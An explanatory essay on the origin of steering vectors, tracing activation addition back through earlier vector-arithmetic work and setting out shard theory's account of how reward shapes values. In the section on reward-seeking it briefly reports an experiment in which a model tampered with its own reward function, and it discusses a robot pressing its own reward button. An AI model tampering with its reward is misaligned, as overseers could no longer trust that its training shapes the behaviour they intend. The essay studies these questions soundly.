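# Shard theory and the origin of steering vectors

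## What steering vectors are and what is being asked about their origin

A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a neural network's internal state while the network runs, in order to change its behaviour. The network needs no retraining, and its behaviour returns to normal once the additions stop. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, took a language model that completed "I hate you because" with an insult. When they added a vector made from the words "Love" and "Hate", the model produced a declaration of love instead.

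Alex Turner and several co-workers first tried this in early 2023 on a small network that guides a mouse through mazes, and then on the language model GPT-2-XL. They already believed in shard theory, a 2022 proposal that a trained agent's values are many learned computations, each activated by certain situations. This history raises two questions: whether the steering results are evidence for shard theory, and whether anyone would have found the method without the theory. People easily confuse the two, and the answers may well differ.

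### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a maze or numbers that stand for words, and processes them in layers. Each layer multiplies and adds, then passes its results to the next, and the last layer produces the output. The multipliers are called weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every input. The intermediate results are called activations, and they differ from one input to the next. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The weights are like a computer program's code, and the activations are like the values in memory while the program runs. Retraining changes the weights, whereas steering leaves them as they are and changes some activations partway through a forward pass, before the remaining layers run.

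A policy network maps an observation to probabilities over actions. In the sample code of OpenAI's *Part 3*, an introduction to policy optimization, the network produces one score per possible action, and the program turns the scores into probabilities and randomly samples an action from them. A maze-solving agent does this at every square. A language model similarly assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

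GPT-2-XL is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. For each token of its input, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its own output to it. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as doing no processing itself. In GPT-2-XL, each vector has 1,600 entries.

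An experimenter who steers a model by adding a vector to the stream is doing by hand what every layer already does. Elhage and colleagues also point out that added information persists unless a later layer actively removes it, so all the later layers can read the added vector. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information from one token's stream to another's, can carry the vector's effect to later words in the text. The later layers may still not do anything sensible with it.

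### Concepts as directions

Adding one fixed vector to many different inputs can make a model "more loving" only if becoming more loving corresponds to roughly the same shift in the activations each time. Researchers call this linear representation, meaning that the network encodes a concept as a direction in activation space and the concept's strength as the length along that direction.

The idea is older than transformers. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its prominence to 2013, when researchers noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". The pattern did not always hold, and GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. The name "linear representation hypothesis" caught on only later. Lee and colleagues count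 2 new papers that used it in 2022, 11 in 2023 and 447 in 2025. So Turner's group was working with an old observation that was not yet a standard assumption with a name.

The strong version of the hypothesis holds that all the features a network uses are linear directions, and the weak version holds that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Some language models, for instance, place the days of the week on a circle. If the days are evenly spaced, the vector from Monday to Tuesday, added to Friday, gives a point outside the circle that is nearest to Thursday, so no single vector can move every day forward by one. The weak version is very hard to refute, because a failure for one concept in one model doesn't rule out linear directions for other concepts or in other models. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies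 the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset.

Whether a feature appears to be linearly encoded can depend heavily on how it is defined. In a model trained on the board game Othello, researchers first used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a fact off the activations, to tell black stones from white ones. These probes were 62 to 75% accurate. Accuracy reached 99% when the probes were trained to tell the current player's stones from the opponent's, which showed that the model encoded the board linearly, relative to the current player.

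Reading a concept off the activations is also a weaker result than changing behaviour through it, because a network may carry information it never uses. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss an experiment in which Anthropic researchers found a direction in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when a text or picture concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held the direction's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as showing that the direction has a causal role in producing the output. The experiment does show that the direction can drive the output, but ten times the normal maximum is far outside the model's ordinary working range, so the result is weaker evidence about how the model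 produces its answers without intervention. The same reservation applies to any theory of an agent's values based on a steering experiment.

### The formula, with an example

Turner and his co-workers call their way of making a steering vector activation addition, or ActAdd for short. In one line:

h' = h + c(h(x+) - h(x-))

h stands for the activations at one chosen layer during the forward pass that the experimenter wants to change, and h' for those activations after the change. The inputs x+ and x- differ in the property of interest, for example "Love" and "Hate", or a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. The steering vector is the difference between h(x+) and h(x-), the activations that these inputs produce at the same layer. The coefficient c sets how strongly to add the vector, and a negative c reverses the vector's direction.

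To steer a language model, Turner and colleagues first pad the shorter of the two contrasting prompts so that both have the same number of tokens. They run the model on each and record the residual stream at the input to the chosen layer. They then subtract one record from the other and multiply the difference by the coefficient c. Finally, they run the model on the user's prompt and add the result at the input to that layer, at a chosen token position, before the forward pass continues. They chose the layer and c by trying out values, and the absolute value of c was usually below 15. The procedure needs only two prompts and no training.

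As a made-up example, suppose a layer has only two activations instead of 1,600. The first tracks how friendly the text is, and the second tracks something the later layers need to produce grammatical sentences. The word "Love" gives (3, 4) and the word "Hate" gives (-1, 3), so the steering vector is (4, 1). The user's hostile prompt gives (-2, 5). Suppose also that the next word is either kind or cruel, and that the later layers give the kind word a probability of 1/(1 + e^-a), where a is the first activation.

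| Coefficient c | Activations after the addition | Probability of the kind word |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | (-6, 4) | 0.2% |
| 0 (no steering) | (-2, 5) | 12% |
| 0.5 | (0, 5.5) | 50% |
| 1 | (2, 6) | 88% |

The rule that turns activations into probabilities belongs to the weights, and it is the same in every row. Only its input has moved.

The example also shows why the formula contains a subtraction. Adding the activations for "Love" alone would give (1, 9), which needlessly nearly doubles the second activation. "Love" and "Hate" are both single English words and have most of their second activation in common, so the subtraction removes most of it. The small remainder does harm only when c is large. At c = 20 the activations are (78, 25), and if the later layers can handle a second activation of at most 10 or so, the model writes nonsense. The direction is computed from the network's activations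 for two words the experimenter chooses, so nobody has to know beforehand which activation stands for friendliness. That is a large part of the method's appeal when there are 1,600 activations whose meaning nobody has worked out.

ActAdd is one of several ways to build a steering vector. Turner and colleagues took the term "steering vector" from earlier researchers who had searched for such vectors by gradient descent, the optimization method also used to train networks. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a common method, which is to average the activations over each of two groups of examples and subtract one average from the other. Activation engineering covers any technique that changes a model's behaviour by modifying its activations as it runs, whether or not it adds a vector. These distinctions matter for credit, because the question of who discovered steering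 vectors has a different answer from the question of who first computed one by subtracting the activations of two forward passes.

### What reward does

The maze agent was trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, a program awards it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* describes the key idea of one common family of these algorithms as pushing up the probability of actions that lead to a higher return (the total reward over an episode) and pushing down the probability of the others. The algorithm can change those probabilities only by changing weights, so it somewhat strengthens whatever computations inside the network led to a rewarded action and makes them more likely to produce that action again in a similar situation. Shard theory builds on this account of training.

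A policy network need not observe its reward. Training uses the reward to update the network's weights, and it can reinforce any computation that happened to earn reward, including one that pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a situation unlike its training keeps its capabilities but pursues a goal other than the intended one. They trained an agent on game levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end.

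### Evidence for a theory and credit for a discovery

If a theory leads its adherents to try something unusual and it works, it doesn't follow that the theory is true or that the discovery depended on it.

Philosophers of science distinguish the "context of discovery", which concerns how someone came to an idea, from the "context of justification", which concerns what supports it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Scientific Discovery*). A result E supports a theory T to the extent that P(E | T), the probability of the result if the theory is true, exceeds P(E | not T), its probability if the theory is false. If a steering experiment had a 0.8 probability of success either way, its success would leave the odds on the theory unchanged. With a probability of 0.8 if the theory is true and 0.2 if it is false, success would multiply the odds by four. The ratio of these probabilities does not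 depend on who thought of the experiment or why.

A theory's history still matters indirectly. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell held that a good hypothesis must predict phenomena that nobody has yet observed. A prediction recorded before the result is useful because nobody can have tailored the theory to fit the result afterwards. But it supports the theory only if rival views made the result less likely.

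The French engineer Sadi Carnot made a lasting discovery while holding a false theory. In 1824 he showed that the work an engine can get from a given quantity of heat has a limit that depends only on the temperatures between which the engine runs, whatever fluid it uses. Physicists still accept this result, but they later gave up the caloric theory Carnot held, on which heat is a weightless fluid that can't be created or destroyed. Norton (2022), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, argues that the error helped Carnot, because treating heat as a conserved fluid let him argue from the impossibility of perpetual motion alone, without a second law of thermodynamics.

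Steam engines also illustrate the converse, that people can find a method without knowing the true theory that explains it. *June 12, 1824* (2009), a short history from the American Physical Society, recounts that by Carnot's time engineers had developed the steam engine fairly far with very little science behind it. Early engines had efficiencies as low as 3%, but they worked, and engineers built them without thermodynamics, the theory that explains why they worked.

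So whether shard theory is true is a separate question from whether it deserves credit for steering vectors. Crediting a theory with a discovery can mean that it prompted the experiment, that it gave good reason to expect the experiment to work, or that the discovery could not have happened without it. Carnot's case shows how these differ. According to the American Physical Society, he was prompted by the conviction that England's better steam technology had helped to bring down Napoleon, and his own family's fortunes with him. That conviction gave him no reason to expect any particular result about heat. The justification he did have came largely from his father, Lazare Carnot, who had already produced a general theory of ordinary machines and had shown that the most efficient ones avoid sudden shocks and can run in reverse. Norton writes that it is an "unanswerable historical question"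 whether Sadi would have found his own theory, or even looked for one, without his father's as a template.

Each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence. What the participants wrote at the time and what they later remembered are the evidence for what prompted the steering experiments and what kept the participants working on them. Their persistence matters because some philosophers put a stage of pursuit between having an idea and testing it, and a theory can keep people working on a hunch that others would have dropped. Whether shard theory justified the expectation depends on the argument as it stood in early 2023, and on how far the older arithmetic of word vectors could have justified it alone. The claim that steering vectors could not have appeared without shard theory is the hardest of the three to support. The participants' own testimony can hardly establish it, because nobody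 can observe what they would have done without the theory. The best evidence is whether people who did not hold the theory arrived at the same method, and how soon. A historian of steering vectors is better placed than Norton to find such evidence, since several groups were editing the activations of language models in the same few years.

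## Editing networks by adding vectors, 2013 to early 2023

When Turner's group published their GPT-2-XL results in May 2023, they wrote that others had already steered language models by adding vectors, but that they were the first to do it without optimization. *Activation Addition*, the first version of their preprint (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), distinguished learned vectors, whose numbers an optimizer adjusts step by step until the model's output is right, from computed vectors, which require only running the model forward, recording activations and subtracting. Their claim to be first affects how much credit shard theory deserves, because the more of the method already existed in January 2023, the less shard theory could have contributed.

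### Word vectors and smiling faces

The analogy between king and queen comes from Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, who in 2013 trained small networks to predict words from their context, which gave every word a learned vector. Written as an edit to one word, the analogy is

queen ≈ king + (woman - man)

and a companion paper found the same pattern for capitals, with Paris ≈ France + (Madrid - Spain). The difference in brackets is computed, though from vectors that training had produced. This arithmetic steers nothing. The researchers work out the right-hand side and look up the word whose vector lies nearest, and no network runs on the result. So it remained open whether the layers of a network could go on working with a vector that somebody had altered.

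For image generators the answer came two years later. Such a network starts from a latent vector, a list of numbers that encodes a picture, and turns it into the picture. Larsen and colleagues found in 2015 that visual attributes correspond to directions among these latent vectors. *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021), a tutorial, explains the method with a smile. Take the latent vector of a smiling face and subtract the latent vector of the same person's neutral face. Call the difference z_s. For a neutral face with latent vector z_n, the generator then receives

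z = z_n + η z_s

and draws the face smiling, more broadly as η grows. A negative η takes a smile away. This is already the ActAdd formula, with a contrasting pair, a subtraction and a coefficient. The difference is in where the sum goes, which is the start of the generator and not the middle of a running network.

White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, computed his "smile vector" from averages, subtracting the mean latent vector of faces without a smile from the mean of faces with one. The vector turned out to make faces less masculine as well. In CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs he used, women smile more often than men, and the subtraction picks up both differences. Suppose that attributes simply add up, that s is the shift for smiling and that g is the shift from man to woman. If women make up 65% of the smiling faces and 50% of the others (numbers made up for the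 example), then

mean(smiling) - mean(not smiling) = s + (0.65 - 0.50)g = s + 0.15g

White fixed this by replicating images until both groups had the same gender balance, which makes the second term zero. He separated smiling from having an open mouth in the same way. A pair of photographs of one person has no gender term, but it includes every other difference between the two shots, such as lighting, which averaging over many images would reduce. Everyone who later computed a steering vector faced the same choice between using a closely matched pair and averaging over many examples.

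Arithmetic on latent vectors is also less surprising than arithmetic in the middle of a network. The generator gets all its information about the picture from the latent vector, and its designers train it on many such vectors so that nearby ones give similar pictures. Nobody trains the middle layers of an image classifier to accept sums. Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes*, nevertheless got good results by moving the mid-network activations of ordinary pretrained image networks along straight lines. They could make a face older or younger, or add glasses or a smile, sometimes as well as the best specialised systems. But a network that recognises images can't draw them, so they searched for an image whose activations matched the edited ones, rather than running the remaining layers on the edited activations.

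### Averages inside translation and language models

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, wanted to control what a translation system writes. One of their motives was gender bias. Google Translate turned Turkish sentences with no gender in them into "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse". In the part of the network that reads the source sentence, they overwrote single neurons (here, single activations) with the value

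α = μ1 + β(μ1 - μ2)

where μ1 and μ2 are the neuron's average activations for the two classes of words, for example past and present verbs, and β is a number they tuned. Overwriting one neuron changed the tense from past to present in up to 67% of cases, at a cost of about 2 points of BLEU, a 100-point score for overlap with a reference translation. Grammatical number was harder, at 37%, and gender reached only 21%, with five neurons each. Bau and colleagues suspected that the network spreads these two properties over more neurons. When they pushed a number neuron too far, "The interested parties" came out in Spanish as "Gran útil", roughly "great useful", which is nonsense but correctly singular.

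Overwriting a neuron's activation is similar to adding a steering vector, but a steering vector is the same for every input. Setting a neuron to α adds α - a, where a is its current activation, so the amount added varies with the input.

In *It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020), Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues tried to make a transformer translate words by editing their vectors. Google had trained the model, multilingual BERT (mBERT), to fill in missing words in Wikipedia text in 104 languages. The researchers changed the part of a word's vector that encodes its language and kept the part that encodes its meaning. They made this edit at the last layer, where the only step left is choosing the word. The correct translation was the model's top guess 10.5% of the time, compared with 3.6% when they picked the nearest word vector instead. A plain prompt of the form "The word X in French is" succeeded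 44.9% of the time.

A year later Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, moved this kind of edit into the middle of the network. They ran sentences through mBERT with its weights frozen and recorded each word's vector at layers 2, 7 and 12 of 12. For a property such as gender they averaged the vectors of all masculine words and of all feminine words. To change a word from label z to label z', they added the difference:

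h' = h + α(q(z') - q(z))

Here q is the average vector of a label. Each neuron has its own coefficient α, which is 8 for the neuron ranked most important for the property and falls towards 0 down the ranking. Neurons below a chosen rank are left unchanged. The simplest of the three rankings measures a neuron's importance by the size of the difference between its averages for different labels. The remaining layers then run, and the model outputs a word.

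Antverg and Belinkov counted an edit as a success when the model kept the word and changed only the property, for example "sleeps" to "slept". In Spanish, editing 50 of the 768 neurons at layer 2 changed the gender and kept the word in 37% of cases, even though ten more layers then processed the altered vector. The total error rate, which includes these successes, was 49%, so the edit broke something else in another 12% of cases. Setting the same number of neurons to zero never changed the gender and caused errors in 1% of cases.

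Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, did something similar with GPT-2, which writes text freely. They collected between 100 and 1,000 sentences that contain a concept, and a set without it, and ranked every neuron by how well its activation distinguished the two sets. While the model wrote, they held the top neurons at their average value for sentences with the concept. As few as 3 neurons could be enough to make the concept appear in the text. For "bird" and the opening "Once upon a time", the model wrote about an invasion of house sparrows with 60 neurons held, and little but "bird bird bird" with 200, which is 0.048% of the neurons they examined in that model. They also evened out the probabilities of "she" and "he" after sentences about occupations, using a median of 15 neurons.

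None of this required gradient descent. *Self-conditioning* also had a forerunner, *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020), which claims to be the first work to condition an off-the-shelf language model without fine-tuning, retraining or additional parameters. Turner's group made their own claim to priority three years later.

### Vectors found by optimization

Dathathri and colleagues did use gradients in Plug and Play Language Models (2019). A separate attribute model scores how well the text fits a desired attribute, for example by the probability of words about a topic. Before GPT-2 generates each word, the method uses the gradient of this score to shift the model's stored activations slightly in the direction that raises it. The shift is recalculated each time from the text so far, so there is no fixed vector to reuse on other prompts.

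Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, did produce vectors that can be saved, and ActAdd owes them the name "steering vector". They froze the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and chose a target sentence. They started from a random vector z, added it inside the model and used gradient descent to change z until the model, given only a marker for the beginning of a text, wrote the sentence:

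z = argmax Σ log p(x_t | x_<t, z)

The sum runs over the tokens x_t of the sentence, and argmax picks the z that makes the whole sentence most probable. The method worked nearly perfectly in the middle of the network. Adding the vector at layer 6, and only at the first token, produced output that scored 99.8 BLEU against the target sentence. A vector added to the word embeddings at the bottom scored 34, and one added just before the output scored 6.7. Turner and colleagues later cited this result when they too found that the middle layers worked best.

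Gradient descent can find any setting of 768 numbers that gives the wanted output, including settings that no real text would produce. A vector found this way can therefore make the model output a sentence even if the model has no direction for that sentence in ordinary use. A vector recorded from real prompts is better evidence of the directions the model ordinarily uses, because nobody has fitted it to the output.

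The sentiment experiment by Subramani and colleagues is much closer to ActAdd. They optimized a vector for each of 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews, then subtracted one group's average from the other's. To reverse a review's sentiment, they multiplied this difference by a coefficient λ and added it to the review's vector. "The taste is excellent!" stayed the same at λ = 1, became a repetitive phrase about bitter taste at 1.5, and became "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. Overall, the method did about as well as autoencoders built for this task, but clearly worse than the best systems derived from machine translation. Ten examples per class worked almost as well as 100. The subtraction requires no optimization, but every review's vector must be optimized first, including that of the review to be changed. Replacing the optimized vectors with activations recorded during a forward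 pass gives ActAdd's formula.

Hilton and colleagues (2020) also used optimization, in their case to find edits to a game-playing network. Their agent was trained on CoinRun, the coin game that Langosco and colleagues used. They identified features that represented particular objects and made small edits to the network that blinded the agent to those objects, which clearly affected its play. This is the nearest precedent for making a maze agent ignore cheese, but the edits removed information, and Hilton and colleagues had no vector they could add to draw the agent towards something.

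Li and colleagues (2022) changed the activations of Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts Othello moves, until a trained non-linear probe decoded a different board from them. The model's predicted moves then fitted the edited board. In March 2023, Neel Nanda showed that adding or subtracting a linear probe's direction was enough to change the board, which makes the edit a vector addition, though with a learned vector.

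Two papers from December 2022 each contain part of what ActAdd combines. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a task, subtracted the old weights from the new ones, and then added or subtracted this difference to give a model the skill or take it away. ActAdd does the same arithmetic on activations, but task arithmetic requires fine-tuning first, and the change stays in the weights until someone undoes it. Burns and colleagues looked for a direction in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. They fed the model each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer, and searched for a direction along which the two versions came out as opposites, without being told which answer was right. The inputs are contrasting pairs, as in ActAdd, but Burns and colleagues used their direction to read answers off the model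 and did not add it to the activations. Turner's group named the "truth vector" work as the inspiration for trying to subtract a "cheese" vector.

### Was activation addition the first method without optimization?

The claim of May 2023 is wrong if taken literally. In 2021, Antverg and Belinkov added a difference of recorded activations to the middle layers of a frozen transformer and changed the model's output in the direction they wanted. They multiplied the difference for each neuron by a separate coefficient, but the result was still one fixed vector for each change of label. They tried values between 1 and 12 for β, the largest coefficient, and kept the one that worked best. Turner and colleagues also chose their coefficient and layer by trial, so if this counts as optimization in one case, it does in both.

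One defence is that mBERT isn't a language model in the sense that Turner's group had in mind. It restores missing words in someone else's sentence, so changing a word's gender is a much smaller achievement than changing what a model goes on to say over several sentences. Antverg and Belinkov also had a different aim. They wanted to know which neurons the network uses, and they mention controlling the output mainly as a benefit, for example in countering gender bias. For GPT-2, the defence is that Suau and colleagues overwrote neurons rather than adding a vector. Both replies are fair, but if the claim holds only for models that write freely and only for addition, it is much narrower than "first without optimization".

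The *Activation Addition* preprint shows how the gap may have arisen. Its table of earlier work sorts methods by where the vector comes from: fine-tuning, a gradient search for each query, linear probes combined with differences in certain attention heads, and, for ActAdd alone, differences between pairs of prompts. The table has no row for differences between the averages of labelled examples, the method Antverg and Belinkov used. The probe row is for inference-time intervention, which another group developed independently in 2023. The preprint's more specific claims are more accurate, since everyone who had computed vectors for language models before 2023 needed labelled data, while ActAdd needs two prompts in ordinary English.

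*The World Inside Neural Networks*, a later article by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, cites Bau, Antverg and Belinkov, and Subramani alongside Turner for steering with differences between contrasting activations. The citations are imprecise, since Bau and colleagues overwrote neurons and Subramani and colleagues optimized their vectors. Still, they are fair evidence that people in the field think ActAdd had predecessors.

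### The combination missing in January 2023

| Work | Model | Place of the edit | Source of the vector or value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikolov and colleagues, 2013 | Word vectors | None; the result is looked up | Computed from learned word vectors |
| Larsen and colleagues, 2015; White, 2016 | Image | Latent space | Computed: difference of examples or averages |
| Upchurch and colleagues, 2016 | Image | Mid-network, but later layers do not run on it | Computed from example images |
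| Bau and colleagues, 2018 | Translation | Mid-network; neurons overwritten | Computed from averages |
| Dathathri and colleagues, 2019 | Language | Mid-network | Gradient at every step |
| Gonen and colleagues, 2020 | Language (fills in words) | Last layer | Computed |
| Hilton and colleagues, 2020 | Agent | Mid-network; information removed | Optimized |
| Antverg and Belinkov, 2021 | Language (fills in words) | Layers 2, 7 and 12 of 12 | Computed: difference of averages |
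| Suau and colleagues, 2021 | Language | Mid-network; neurons overwritten | Computed from averages |
| Subramani and colleagues, 2022 | Language | Mid-network | Optimized; sentiment shift computed from optimized vectors |
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | Language-type model of Othello | Mid-network | Found with trained probes |
| Ilharco and colleagues, 2022 | Image and language | Weights | Difference after fine-tuning |
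| Burns and colleagues, 2022 | Language | None; the direction is only read | Learned from contrasting pairs |

None of these works added a vector, learned or computed, to the activations of a network that pursues a goal. The gap was smaller for language models. None of the works recorded a model's activations on two contrasting inputs, subtracted them once, and added the result at a middle layer while the model generated text. But image researchers had used single pairs since 2015, Antverg and Belinkov had added computed differences at middle layers, and Subramani and colleagues had steered GPT-2 with a fixed vector. Nobody in this line of work had checked whether a single pair, without averaging or fitting, gives a direction clean enough for a network's later layers to use. White's trouble with smiles and gender was a reason to doubt it. Researchers also had little practical reason to find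 out, since anyone who already had 100 labelled examples could simply average them.

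## Shard theory in 2022 and why it pointed to activations

Shard theory began as an attempt to explain how people learn their values. Quintin Pope, a computer science PhD student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, a postdoc at the University of California, Berkeley, set it out in a September 2022 essay called "The shard theory of human values". They assumed that most of the cortex starts out nearly random, and that the brain then learns by predicting its sensory input and by reinforcement. Genes can wire up some simple rewards, such as a response to the taste of sugar. They can't directly wire up loyalty to friends, because a newborn's brain has no concept of a friend to attach it to, so people must learn most of their values.

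They meant the account to cover artificial networks too. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope said that the main mechanism of human learning is basically reward signals and loss minimization (adjusting a network to shrink its errors), as in deep learning. He also thought that the best way to give an AI human values is to repeat the process that produces them in people. By analogy, he argued that someone copying a painting without knowing which of its properties matter should paint another one rather than photograph it, because a photograph misses the texture of the brushwork.

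Pope and Turner define a shard of value as the "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". A reinforcement event is an occasion when reward changes the brain or the network. "Downstream" means those past events produced the computations, and "contextually activated" means the computations influence decisions only in some situations.

### How reward builds a shard

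A baby sees a pouch of juice, grabs it and drinks. The sugar triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the computations that led to the drinking. At first these are little more than a reflex, roughly "if there is juice in front of me, grab it and drink". Later the baby has a world model, an internal picture of its surroundings that includes things out of sight. One day the juice is behind the baby, who happens to turn round, sees it and drinks. This time the reward also strengthens turning round when the world model places juice behind the baby. After many such episodes, the computations respond to the concept of juice, and the baby goes after juice wherever it believes juice to be, even when it can't see any.

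*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, describes friendship in the same way. A friend's smile triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke.

Turner gave an artificial example in another 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". A person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can, and each press updates the robot's network. While the robot cleans up, the active computations in its network concern trash, for example "if trash is near the centre of view, grab it", so the update strengthens those. Turner argued that the robot wouldn't press the button itself if it later learned what the button does, because training has never strengthened a computation aimed at the button. A robot trying to get as much reward as possible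 would press it. The trained robot may correctly predict that pressing the button would make it press again, but none of its computations favour that result.

Turner concluded that agents trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily value reward, and that a reward function is a tool that shapes the agent, like a chisel, rather than a statement of what the agent values.

The argument leaves open which computations reward strengthens. If the training room is blue, reward would equally strengthen a computation that aims at blue walls. Turner used this example to show that aiming at reward is only one of many possibilities, but the same ambiguity makes the robot's values hard to predict, because it could have come to care about trash, cans or the corner where the can stands. Reward was just as ambiguous in the coin game of Langosco and colleagues, where it did not determine whether the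 agent would pursue the coin or the right-hand end of the level.

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher outside the shard theory group, made a different objection in "Shard Theory in Nine Theses" (December 2022). He argued that the more varied the training tasks are, the fewer things always accompany reward. An agent that likes red objects earns full reward only where the goal is red, whereas an agent that aims at reward itself does well on every task, so broad training should favour the reward-seeking agent. Turner reasoned in 2022 that reward strengthens the computations that lead to it, and that seeking reward could probably become an agent's main goal only if it began early in training, when the agent does not yet know about reward. In 2025 he conceded that this reasoning fails for language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

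Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning alone will not produce agents that primarily seek reward. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers nudged the model Claude step by step towards tampering with its own reward function, and Claude tampered in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is weak evidence, because a model might want reward and still have learned not to tamper, and Turner says that nobody knows how to test reliably for reward-seeking that involves no tampering. The writer Gwern makes a broader objection, recorded in the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner had limited his essay to policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely, and had acknowledged that other algorithms might differ. This disagreement matters little for steering, because a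 desire for reward could itself be one shard among several.

### Several shards and one decision

The baby with a juice shard also has shards for toys and for friendly adults, and it can't go to all of them at once. Pope and Turner describe the shards as bidding. An active juice shard makes the baby more likely to choose plans that its world model predicts will lead to juice, and perhaps less likely to choose plans that it predicts won't. A baby that kept turning back and forth between the juice and the adult would get neither, so learning also tends to remove dithering. In the AXRP interview, Pope added that values affect which plans occur to a person. Someone whose mother is in a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion throwing her body out.

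Pope and Turner gave no formula for the bidding. A simple one would be

score(p, s) = a1(s) b1(p) + a2(s) b2(p) + ...

where p is a plan and s the situation. The number a1(s) is how strongly the situation activates shard 1, and b1(p) is how much shard 1 favours the plan. As an illustration, suppose the trash robot has a trash shard and a charging shard. The trash shard favours cleaning with a strength of 1, the charging shard favours recharging with a strength of 1, and neither cares about the other plan. The score of cleaning is then a1 and that of recharging a2. If the robot chooses at random according to the scores, in the way that a policy network chooses its actions, it cleans with probability 1/(1 + e^-(a1 - a2)).

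| Situation | Trash shard a1 | Charging shard a2 | Probability of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trash in view, battery half full | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| Trash behind a door, battery half full | 0 | 1 | 27% |
| Trash in view, battery nearly empty | 3 | 5 | 12% |

An agent that maximizes one fixed objective has constants in place of a1(s) and a2(s), but it can still act differently in different situations. A robot whose only objective is to get as much trash as possible into the can will recharge when its battery is low, because it can't collect trash with a dead battery. So behaviour that varies with the situation is not by itself evidence of shards. The row with the door is better evidence, if the robot knows about the trash behind the door and could easily get there, because a fixed objective gives it no reason to care less about trash it can't see. People do behave like this. For example, they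 sometimes eat biscuits only because the biscuits are on the table.

Shards also differ from reflexes, which link a situation directly to an action without a plan or a prediction. A robot whose only reflex is to grab trash in front of it does nothing about trash behind a door, whereas a shard that has become attached to the concept of trash can favour opening the door, even if only weakly. Shards share one world model, and Pope and Turner estimated that most of them are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is, so they are not small people inside the agent.

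It is hard to tell shards from a fixed objective by behaviour alone, because adding terms to the objective, such as one for visible trash, can always make it fit whatever the robot does. Finding out whether the network computes something like a1(s), a quantity that varies with the situation and determines how much trash counts, requires looking inside the network.

### The argument for changing activations

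If a network does compute such quantities, an experimenter could change them. The argument runs as follows.

1. An agent's values are contextually activated.
2. Which value governs the agent at a given moment is therefore a fact about its current situation.
3. A network holds such facts in its activations.
4. Changing the activations should therefore change which value governs.

Julian Schulz, who gave feedback on the GPT-2-XL experiments, made this argument in similar words. He wrote that an agent's general behaviour is in its weights, while its activations only contain the answer to the question "which situation am I in right now". If shard theory is correct, the agent has no single overarching goal and its current goal is part of that answer, so altering activations could alter its goals, though he said this isn't obvious at first glance. He added that it might be harder to direct an agent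 towards goals for which it has no shard.

Schulz wrote this to explain Turner's algebraic value-editing conjecture, that simple activation additions can deeply change alignment-relevant properties of a model without retraining. Turner's group published Schulz's explanation with the GPT-2-XL results in May 2023, two months after the conjecture and the maze results. It explains well why shard theorists found steering plausible, but it was published too late to show that anyone had reasoned this way before the first experiment.

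For the robot, the argument means subtracting 4 from a1 while trash is in view and the battery is half full. The trash shard falls from 3 to -1, and the probability of cleaning drops from 88% to 12%, the same as when the battery is nearly empty. The robot still detects the trash and can still pick it up, and its weights haven't changed.

Most of the argument depends on the claim that values are contextually activated, and in 2022 the support for that claim came mainly from observations of people and from thought experiments. The coin agent had shown that training can produce an unintended goal. But an agent whose only goal was to reach the right-hand end in every situation would behave the same way, so the result does not favour several shards over one wrong objective.

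If we accept that claim, the next step follows almost by definition, as long as "situation" includes whatever the agent remembers and believes. The step to activations is even safer because it holds for any network, whatever its values. The weights stay fixed, so any difference between two forward passes must lie in the input or the activations. The made-up robot keeps its governing value in one compact place, a1, but this argument doesn't show that a real network does. "The trash shard is active" could loosely describe thousands of small effects spread over many layers.

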